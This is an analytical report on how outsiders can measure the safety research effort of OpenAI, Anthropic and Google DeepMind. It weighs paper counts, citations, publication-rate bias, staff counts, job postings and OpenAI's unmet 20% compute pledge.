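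A change in how labs work with outsiders can also create a trend. For example, a lab's staff might write ten safety papers a year by themselves, then start a mentoring program that adds ten more a year, each with one lab mentor and four outside authors, including the first author. The lab's yearly count would stay at ten by first author, but rise to 12 by fractional counting and 20 by any author.

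The labs have done something close to this. The Future of Life Institute found that researchers from all three were mentoring at MATS, and that Anthropic also had its own program to fund and mentor outside researchers. An any-author count would include many of the resulting papers, so it is closer to measuring the research that a lab helped make possible. A first-author count would exclude most of them and is closer to measuring the research that the lab's own staff led. Fractional counting is the best single choice for tracking a lab's effort over time, provided that the analyst uses it for every year.

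### Citations as a measure of quality

None of these rules distinguishes an important paper from a trivial one. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post about the study by Delaney and colleagues, calls counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. A lab could also raise its count by splitting one project into three papers.

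Citations, the number of times later papers refer to a work, are the usual alternative to counting papers. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind also published more of these papers than any of the six. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, Anthropic 131 and Google DeepMind 72, compared with 22 for the universities.

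A single missing paper can change these citation figures substantially. The collection seems to omit the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. OpenAI's recorded research had 17,709 citations in total, so adding this paper would raise the total by 73% and the average per paper from 278 to about 470. A large part of OpenAI's safety citations would then depend on whether InstructGPT counts as safety research.

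Citations are especially misleading for trends. A paper from 2020 had five years to be cited before Strauss and colleagues finished gathering their data, while one from early 2025 had a few weeks. Total citations would therefore be lower for papers published in the most recent years, even if the research was improving. An analyst could avoid this by counting only the citations each paper received in its first two years and comparing the paper with others from the same year. This would leave out the newest papers, which people most want to know about.

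Company papers also attract citations for reasons other than quality. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers were more likely than university papers to be among the most cited 1%, even after accounting for topic. The companies may do better research, but a paper about a model that thousands of researchers use will be cited by many of them regardless of its quality. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, so they don't show whether anyone used a safety method in a product.

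Expert judgment would be a better test of quality, but it is hard to get. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score every paper on his list so he could compare the labs' output adjusted for quality, but he gave up, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers. A smaller version might be feasible, for example with a few researchers each scoring 30 papers drawn at random from different years, with the labs' names removed. They would recognize some of the papers anyway, but their scores would still be more informative about a trend than raw citations.

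### Where the counts agree, and when they begin

A lab can publish more safety research while safety's share of its output falls, so results that seem contradictory can all be true. The institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers rose from 7 to 20 between 2023 and 2025, while Finke estimated that safety's share of Anthropic's posts was falling. For OpenAI, both the count and the estimated share rose over the same two years, although the 2023 count was only two papers.

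Google DeepMind's pattern looks like the reverse of Anthropic's. The institute's count was flat or slightly down, but Finke's estimated share was slightly up, which is consistent with a fall in the lab's total output. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers companies and universities made public declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The lab may have been holding back more of its research, in which case the rising safety share could mean only that it was publishing less on other topics.

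Together, these sources suggest that the number of safety papers from the three labs rose from 2023 to 2025, mostly because of Anthropic. They don't establish a decline at any lab. The evidence is too weak to say whether safety's share rose or fell overall, and how the labs rank depends on how papers are counted.

For the effect of commercialization, the starting dates are a bigger problem than any of the disagreements.

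| Collection | Years covered | Earliest commercial step with some data from before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, yearly table | 2023 to May 2026 | OpenAI's recapitalization, October 2025 |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | OpenAI's paid API, June 2020 |
| Finke, OpenAI posts | 2016 to 2025 | OpenAI's capped-profit company, March 2019 |
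| Finke, Anthropic posts | 2021 to 2025 | First Claude models, March 2023 |
| Finke, Google DeepMind papers | 2023 to 2025 | At most a few months before the merger, April 2023 |

Even where the dates allow a comparison, the collections often include very little from the earlier period. Strauss and colleagues have only five months of papers from before OpenAI's API. Delaney and colleagues published one total for their whole period, so comparing the months before and after ChatGPT would require sorting the 80 papers by date. Finke's collection of posts is the only one that reaches back to OpenAI's years as a pure nonprofit, but it contains few posts a year and relies on their titles. None of the collections covers DeepMind before Google bought it.

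## How does secrecy distort the paper counts?

Counts of papers or posts cover only the research that a lab chooses to release. Frontier labs publish little of the research that improves their best models, because competitors could use it, but they still publish a lot of safety research. Safety therefore makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do. This distortion can grow or shrink from year to year even if nobody at the lab changes projects.

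### The publication rate

A lab's publication rate is the fraction of its finished research of a given kind that it makes public. Let s be the true safety share of a lab's finished research, p the publication rate for safety research, and q the rate for all other research. Of everything the lab finishes, it publishes a fraction ps that is about safety and a fraction q(1 − s) that is not. The safety share that outsiders observe is therefore

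ps / (ps + q(1 − s)).

The published share equals the true share, s, when p and q are equal, and is too high when p is higher than q.

Suppose an invented lab finishes 200 projects a year and 20 of them are about safety, so s is 10% throughout.

| What the invented lab does | p | q | Safety papers | Other papers | Observed safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes most of its work | 80% | 60% | 16 | 108 | 13% |
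| Holds back more of its other work | 80% | 20% | 16 | 36 | 31% |
| Holds back more of its safety work | 40% | 60% | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| Holds back most of both | 20% | 20% | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The observed share rises from about 13% in the first row to about 31% in the second because the lab withheld 72 more of its other papers, even though its research did not change. The observed share is correct only in the last row, where the lab publishes the least.

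Only the ratio of p to q, the publication rates for safety and other research, affects the observed share. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI. If the companies publish safety research at twice the rate of their other research, safety's true share of their research is about 8%. At four times the rate, it is about 4%. The universities' share was 12%, and universities presumably publish nearly everything they finish. If so, a ratio of 1.4 at the companies would be enough to erase the companies' lead.

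The same problem affects trends. Finke estimated that safety's share of OpenAI's posts rose during years when the company gained products to protect. A fall in q would have raised that share even if OpenAI's priorities had stayed the same.

### When labs hold back safety findings

The bias can also run the other way, as in the third row of the table. A lab might not want to publish a study showing that its best-selling chatbot gives bad advice to vulnerable users, or one that explains exactly how its filters work. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for keeping safety research private. Some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors, and some could be useful to foreign governments. Writing a paper also takes time.

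Withholding of this kind can make safety research appear to shrink while it is growing. If the invented lab doubled its safety projects from 20 to 40 out of 200 but published only 30% of them, it would release 12 safety papers, down from 16. With q still at 60%, the observed safety share would fall from 13% to 11%.

Publication rates also differ within safety research. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it. If a lab has ten projects in each area and publishes 90% of its interpretability projects and 30% of those on resisting attacks, it publishes 12 papers. If it then moves half of the interpretability work to resisting attacks, it publishes 9. The published count falls by a quarter even though the lab has the same number of safety projects,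 and interpretability makes up half of the papers but only a quarter of the projects.

### What is known about the rates at OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody outside the labs knows p or q, but there is some evidence of whether they have risen or fallen. For research other than safety, q has probably fallen. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity, planned to encourage academics to publish more open research. It presented the plan as a reaction to frontier companies' decision to share less of their own.

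AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances, according to Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how little AI start-ups publish. Drug companies, by contrast, can protect published findings with patents. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta adds that Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models has become a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid it for them.

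The rate can rise again, though. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal figures on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. OpenAI had never released such figures before, according to 第一财经's *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), a Chinese business report. The figures help readers judge progress by showing how well successive models predict text, but they don't explain how to build a better model.

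Most of the evidence about safety research at OpenAI comes from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about risks crucial, but did not address the claim about publishing.

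Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, gave a milder account when he left that October. He wanted more freedom to publish, and said that reviewers now looked at OpenAI's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on all the topics he cared about. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he also called some limits in industry reasonable and mentioned that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also thought that policy research belonged outside the company more often than safety and security research did, so his experience may be weak evidence about technical papers.

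A similar dispute arose in 2025 over OpenAI's economic research. WIRED reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing the research team's negative findings, such as figures on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had quit over it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes the report and adds that the team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The team's head reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

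Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's work. Research on jobs falls outside most definitions of safety research, so this episode doesn't show that p fell, but it does make it more plausible that OpenAI would withhold a safety study that reflected badly on its products. If labs withhold mainly bad news, the papers they do publish also make their products look safer than they are, and correcting the count wouldn't fix that.

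The latest dispute is about sharing findings with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak wrote on social media that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the research firm auditing the incident.

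OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It did not connect the firings to METR or to the hack. Outsiders can't tell which side is right because the details are still private. Unclear rules could make researchers more cautious about publishing, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

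The accounts also differ about the past. Kokotajlo thought the chill had set in by 2024, while Korbak and colleagues described open disagreement and contact with outside experts as normal until the week they lost their jobs. They had a reason to stress this, since their defense was that they had followed the norms of the time. They were also mostly describing debate and collaboration, which can stay open while publication gets harder.

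There is less evidence about Anthropic, and it mainly concerns outside evaluators, the groups that test a lab's models or safety practices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Weeks earlier, both had promised to let evaluators work freely. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

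An evaluator's report usually won't appear in a count of the lab's own papers. The dispute is still relevant because a lab that worries about trade secrets in an outsider's safety report has the same reason to worry about its employees' papers. We can't estimate p from this evidence. It suggests that OpenAI became more restrictive about research on policy and social effects in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show the trend for technical safety research at either company.

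### From papers to blogs and system cards

OpenAI has meanwhile made it easier to publish some technical safety work. In December 2025 it launched an alignment blog for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post, compares the blog to a lab notebook and promises "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". In *Announcing: OpenAI’s Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) recalled finding more safety research than expected after joining the alignment team that January. Much of it had no suitable outlet because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog.

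This is evidence that p was well below 100% for a reason other than censorship, and that it then rose. The trend in the counts depends on whether they include posts. A lab that finishes 30 pieces of safety research a year and publishes 10 as papers has a p of one third. If it then opens a blog, and the next year publishes 6 papers and 16 posts from another 30 pieces, a count of papers falls by 40%, while a count of papers and posts more than doubles. The amount of research hasn't changed, but p has risen to 73%.

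Posts also vary more than papers do. In 2026 the front page of OpenAI's blog listed both a method for finding the most useful data for safety tests and an essay by Pachocki calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Each counts as one post. OpenAI's main publication index is similarly mixed, listing an automated system for attacking the company's own models alongside the launch of its GPT-5.6 models.

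System cards, the documents a lab releases with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, complicate the count further. Brundage's teams at OpenAI drove the first several. A test for dangerous capabilities that might once have been a separate paper can now be a few pages in a system card, and a count that excludes such documents, as the Future of Life Institute's does with model cards, will miss it. Counting each card as a paper would not solve this, because the number of cards follows the number of product launches.

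Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom 许 cites, says start-ups publish on blogs partly because peer review takes months or years. He thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (a model's internal numbers) for others to check the result. An analyst could apply this test by counting any paper, post or system card section that gives outsiders enough to repeat the work. This would take far more labor than searching for titles, and would exclude some good research on models that the lab can't release.

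### What outsiders could do about it

The easiest precaution is to look only at the number of safety papers a lab publishes. That number is p times the number of safety projects the lab finishes, so changes in q don't affect it. The Future of Life Institute's combined count for the three labs rose by 73% from 2023 to 2025. If the amount of research had stayed flat, the publication rate would also have had to rise by 73%, for example from 40% to 69%. Nothing in the former employees' accounts suggests such a rise at OpenAI, and its alignment blog opened only in the last month of the period. But most of the additional papers came from Anthropic, where there is little evidence on whether the rate changed.

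Every change in p, including a delay, still affects levels. If a lab that publishes 20 papers a year starts holding each one for six months, it will publish about 10 in the first year and 20 again in the next, so the first year will look like a collapse. Levels also don't measure priorities.

An analyst could also list everyone who published safety research at a lab in, say, 2022 and check what they published in each later year. If many of them stayed at the lab but stopped publishing at about the same time, the lab may have started withholding their work. They may also have become managers or moved to products, so the analyst would need to know their current jobs. For people who left, the analyst could compare what they published at the lab with what they published afterwards on similar topics. However, those who resign over publishing limits are hardly typical, and a new job differs from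 the old one in more than its publishing rules.

Tracking authors also misses everyone who has never published. The study that 许 reported on, led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University, looked for papers from AI start-ups with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, and most of those employees aren't researchers. Still, a panel of regular authors would be tiny, and it would consist of the people whose work the company was most willing to release, so it would tend to overstate p. New staff whose work stays private would never enter the panel.

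The most direct method is to ask the labs about their unpublished projects. A full list of titles could reveal trade secrets, but the formula requires only four totals for each year: how many safety projects and other projects the lab finished, and how many of each it published. The labs do answer some direct questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all completed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which covered whistleblowing policies, outside testing and safety teams.

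Labs would still have reasons to bias their answers. They would decide what counts as a project, when it is finished and whether it is about safety, and a broad definition of safety would raise s. A lab with something to hide could decline to answer, leaving a sample of the more open companies. An auditor bound to confidentiality could reduce these biases by drawing a random sample of internal projects and classifying them independently, though projects that managers stopped early would probably still be missing.

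## How many people work on safety at the labs?

A headcount can include safety researchers whose work is never published, whom a count of papers would miss. But the labs say little about how many safety researchers they employ. Most of the public evidence comes from a columnist's estimate, the recollections of former employees, and job advertisements.

### A columnist's estimate

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column from March 2026, relies on a count of safety staff that Olson calls "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3.4% of them worked full-time on safety.

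Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and a "safety" role as undefined. This is a serious gap because alignment research, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The summary also lists roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The xAI figure is plausible because the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there in July 2026.

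If both figures are part of the 373, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had only about 170 safety staff between them, which seems low. The institute counted 29 safety papers from those two labs in 2025 and 9 from OpenAI, so the two labs would have published almost four times as many papers per safety employee as OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may publish less of their work or spend more time on product safeguards, or its figure may cover more kinds of job than the other two. The estimate is good enough to show that safety staff are a small minority at these companies, but not to rank the labs or to use as a baseline for measuring change.

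The 3.4% is a share of all staff, including salespeople and lawyers. The next table shows the share of technical staff instead, under three guesses about how many of the 11,000 are technical.

| Assumed technical share of all staff | Technical staff | Safety share if all 373 are technical | Safety share if only 250 of them are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 7,700 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5,500 | 6.8% | 4.5% |
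| 30% | 3,300 | 11.3% | 7.6% |

An analyst who removes salespeople from the total should also remove any policy or communications staff from the safety count, which is why the table includes the last column. In the first row, removing both groups leaves the share slightly below the original 3.4%. "Technical" is also hard to define at a company that sends engineers to help customers install its products, because those engineers write code but work for the sales side.

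Staff counts are also hard to compare between labs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, but warns that companies don't always measure them in the same way. For Google, it uses the staff of Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees are in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

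Two hypothetical labs each have 2,000 researchers and engineers, 100 of whom work on safety. One also employs 1,500 people in sales, law and administration, while the other relies on its parent company for those jobs. Safety staff make up 2.9% of employees at the first lab and 5% at the second, although their research groups are identical.

The totals can also be out of date. Epoch AI notes that staff figures for Anthropic and OpenAI appear less often than revenue figures. If a company has doubled its staff since last year, dividing this month's safety staff by last year's total gives twice the true share.

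### Specialists, fellows and residents

Some jobs are hard to classify even with a full staff list. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting specialists in particular kinds of harm. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models and strengthen their defenses before release. A weapons expert who does this is clearly working to prevent harm and would belong in a broad count of safety staff, but probably not in a narrow count that leaves out product safeguards.

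Temporary researchers complicate the count in a different way. Anthropic runs a fellowship for people new to the field, and in late 2026 it invited applications for a residency aimed at professors, founders and senior engineers. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, according to Anthropic (2026). They have their own compute budget and work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so they add to the company's safety research while they are there.

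The usual way to count short-term staff is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is a year of full-time work, whether done by one person or several. Forty residents who stay for three months each come to 10 FTEs. If they all arrive in January, a simple headcount shows 40 extra people in February and none in May. The residents could also raise the safety count without raising the total staff count, if that total covers only permanent staff.

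### What the labs told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies how many technical FTEs worked on their safety teams. This is almost exactly the right measure, because it avoids the problems of counting temporary researchers and non-technical staff. Meta, Z.ai and the three labs all returned the survey, but only Z.ai answered this question with a number, "10 or more".

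A lab that doesn't say how many people work on safety may still have a large team. It may not want to help competitors work out whom to recruit, or it may expect journalists to report the figure as a share of its total staff. If safety work is spread over many teams, the lab may also have no agreed list of who does it. Even so, a lab could give a range, such as "between 100 and 200", which would reveal very little to a competitor. If labs gave such ranges every year, outsiders could at least tell whether a team had doubled.

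Z.ai gave only a lower limit of 10 people, so its team could have 10 members or 300, and could have grown rapidly or shrunk. The question also doesn't define "safety team", so each company decides whom to count. This matters most at labs that have moved safety researchers into other groups, the best-known being OpenAI.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined, and promised it part of the company's compute. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. In a public statement about leaving, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

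That August, the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 remained of the about 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up." Besides Sutskever and Leike, the people who left that year included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and at least seven other researchers whom Goldman names.

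After ending Superalignment, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left the company. In February 2026 it also ended its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission inside and outside OpenAI. Much of that team's work was communication, so ending it probably removed less safety research than ending Superalignment did.

OpenAI's remaining safety work is spread over several groups. The company has an alignment team and the other subteams and projects it listed in the Future of Life Institute's survey. It also has a Safety Advisory Group, whose decisions its leadership can override, and a safety and security committee, which it announced in May 2024 and which makes recommendations on major decisions. These last two bodies may affect which models OpenAI releases, but they are little evidence of how many people do safety research.

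Kokotajlo's figures are the only before-and-after staff count for any of these changes, but both are approximate. If the true figures were 33 and 15, more than half of the staff had left, but if they were 27 and 18, only a third had. Kokotajlo was also a public critic of OpenAI and had left four months before he gave the figures, although he still had friends working on AGI safety there.

More importantly, the two numbers cover one group of people over time, so they leave out anyone OpenAI hired later. If a team of 30 lost 14 people and hired 10 replacements, it would still have 26. That is a much smaller decline, though the loss may still be serious if the replacements are less experienced. Comparing Kokotajlo's 16 with the 200 in Mentat's summary would be even more misleading. It would suggest that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than twelvefold in under two years, but the 16 includes only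 people concerned with AGI, while the 200 probably includes people doing many other kinds of safety work.

People also disagree about how much the loss of AGI specialists matters. Goldman reported that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the AI safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. Someone who agrees with them might be content for OpenAI to replace AGI researchers with people who work on today's chatbots. But Goldman also pointed out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from people working on AGI safety.

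### Did the work move to other teams?

OpenAI has responded to criticism of these changes by saying that the safety work moved into other teams. Kokotajlo partly supported this, saying that some of the people who stayed after the Superalignment team ended had joined teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects.

A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may find problems earlier and have more influence on the fixes. But a separate safety team has a leader who can argue for its budget, and its members don't report to a manager with a product to launch. An organization chart doesn't show which effect was larger at OpenAI.

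An outsider could test part of the claim by finding out what each of the 30 or so people who worked on AGI safety in early 2024 did next. Professional profiles would show who left and when. Author lists on papers and contributor lists in system cards would give some idea of what the others worked on, though they'd miss work that OpenAI kept private. The outsider would then need to add the safety staff who joined later.

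Suppose, for example, that 14 of the 30 left, 10 stayed in full-time safety research, and 6 moved to product teams where they spent half of their time on safety. The original group would now provide 13 FTEs of safety research, down from 30. If OpenAI also hired 20 new full-time safety researchers, the total would be 33 FTEs, 10% more than before. OpenAI could truthfully report this increase, and a critic could just as truthfully report that the original group's safety work had fallen by more than half.

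Outsiders would have the most trouble checking how the six transferred people divide their time. OpenAI could count all six as safety staff because they still do some safety work, which would make the count three people too high. The best evidence would be internal records of staff assignments for every year since 2023, with the same definition of safety research throughout. If those records showed that FTEs held steady or rose across May 2024, OpenAI's explanation would be right about the amount of work. If they showed that FTEs fell and stayed lower for a year or more, the reorganization would look more like a cut.

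### Where the leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic shortly after leaving OpenAI. Schulman also joined Anthropic but left after about half a year. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligent AI safely and has no other product. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

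These moves affect the total differently. If 14 safety researchers leave OpenAI, with 8 joining Anthropic and 6 going to nonprofits, OpenAI loses 14, the three labs together lose 6, and the whole field loses none. This assumes that Anthropic created the 8 jobs for them. If it would have filled those jobs with other people, its safety staff is no larger than it would have been, and the three labs together are down by 14. Anthropic may still gain from hiring better researchers, but a headcount wouldn't show it.

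There is some evidence that Anthropic was attracting other engineers too, not just safety researchers. Fortune (2025) reported on a hiring study by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were increasingly more likely to move to Anthropic than the other way around. The study covered engineers in general, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers moved. But it suggests caution about blaming every departure on OpenAI's safety policies. Anthropic was attracting people from DeepMind as well, and safety researchers may have moved for some of the same reasons as everyone else, such as pay or the chance to join a fast-growing company.

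Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also quit over safety concerns in September 2026. In November he spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, as Nolan reported.

### Anthropic's growth

No public data show how many safety staff Anthropic has had each year, but its total headcount sets an upper limit. The company had 85 employees at the start of one year, apparently 2023, and 300 by the time Pasricha wrote *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Nolan puts the figure at more than 5,000 in November 2026. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community.

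If half of Anthropic's employees worked on safety when it had 85, it would need more than 2,500 safety staff today to have the same share, almost seven times Olson's estimate for all four companies together. Even if Olson missed a lot of people, the safety share of Anthropic's staff has almost certainly fallen since its first years. A smaller starting share would weaken this argument, but half is not an extreme guess for a company that Nolan says began as a group of researchers primarily concerned with AI safety.

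The number of safety staff probably rose too, but this is less certain. Anthropic's announcement of the residency names the leaders of three alignment teams (Alignment Science, Alignment Training and Alignment Stress-Testing), and the company also has teams for interpretability and safeguards. But team names don't show how many people work on safety, since five teams could have 60 people in total or 300.

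Rapid growth makes it very likely that safety staff will become a smaller share of any lab's employees. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that some frontier companies were at least doubling their staff every year, while the number of technical safety staff across the field grew by about 21% a year, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. If a safety team grew by 21% a year inside a company that doubled every year, its share of staff would shrink by about 40% a year. A team that started at 10% of staff would make up about 2% after three years, even though it had 77% more people.

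The change in Anthropic's staff may affect its safety culture as well as the statistics. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Five people are a small sample of the thousands who have worked there, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Still, a headcount would not show the difficulty they describe. When nearly everyone in a company worries about AI risk, an engineer with no safety title may raise a problem that a safety team would otherwise have to find.

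### What job advertisements add

The labs advertise jobs publicly, so anyone can see what kinds of people they want to hire. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles at several labs for their Epoch AI study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
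| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which: helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Of which: helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. The figures fit the idea that commercialization changes whom a lab hires, but they have no category for safety. A safety researcher could be counted in the 7% or the 12%, while an engineer who builds filters against misuse might be counted under engineering. The study gives the research share for only one date, so it doesn't show that research hiring fell.

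Denain and Hutcheson also acknowledge that a job advertisement describes a role a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One listing for a research engineer could lead to ten hires or none.

OpenAI had 21 open roles related to designing its own chips, or 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 listings in total. About 50 of those would have been for research and about 200 for sales. A few listings for safety researchers, each meant to fill several positions, could therefore change the size of a safety team considerably while barely affecting these percentages.

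*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an analysis from a personal newsletter, used Claude Code to sort the open roles at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI into categories, including safety. Anthropic had the most safety openings, many of them for engineers on its safeguards team. OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring, and the company's openings in the safety category were for ordinary computer security. At DeepMind, 36% of the openings were in research and only 6% in sales, because Google's existing sales staff can sell DeepMind's models.

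The categories make the safety result hard to interpret, though. "Safety" included security engineers and trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse of a product, while alignment and interpretability were part of "research". The safety count would therefore include someone hired to protect Anthropic's servers but not someone hired to study whether Claude deceives its users. The analysis also found only seven research openings at OpenAI, compared with the 50 or so implied by the Epoch study. The two analyses may cover different dates, but a gap that large probably also reflects different definitions of a research job. The newsletter suggests the number was low because OpenAI's research teams were full, because it was recruiting researchers privately, or because it had shifted from research to products, but the advertisements don't show which.

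A lab that grows has to hire more safety staff to keep their share of its workforce constant. OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees in 2026 as it tried to sell more to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which drew on the same Financial Times story, put the starting headcount at about 4,500. If 200 of those employees worked on safety, their share in March was 4.4%. It would fall to 2.5% if OpenAI reached its target without hiring anyone for safety.

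To keep 4.4% of its staff on safety, OpenAI would need about 156 more safety staff. If it divided its 3,500 new jobs like its March advertisements, about 245 would be in research. Nearly two-thirds of those researchers would have to work on safety, unless OpenAI hired some safety staff into engineering or policy jobs. That is possible, but it would be a very large shift for a company that was mostly advertising for other kinds of work.

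Better data on hiring now exists. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, updated on November 25, 2026, and a database of company staff, updated two days earlier. An analyst could use the archive to count safety openings each month, with and without product safeguards, treating a job readvertised after a week as the same opening. A year-long fall in safety openings as a share of research openings would be reasonable evidence that hiring priorities had changed. It wouldn't show the size of the safety team, because labs also advertise jobs to replace people who quit. A lab that lost 20 safety researchers and sought 20 replacements would post the same number of openings as one that was adding 20.

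## How much computing power went to safety?

A lab can keep all its safety researchers and still cut back their work by giving them too little compute. Safety experiments compete for chips with training new models and serving customers, so how a lab divides its compute should show its priorities fairly directly. However, labs have published very little of this information. OpenAI once promised a share of its compute for safety but has not published how much it delivered, and Anthropic has released a figure for a single week.

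### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It said this work was in addition to its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. The 20% was therefore meant for more than one team, but not for all of OpenAI's safety work.

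The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

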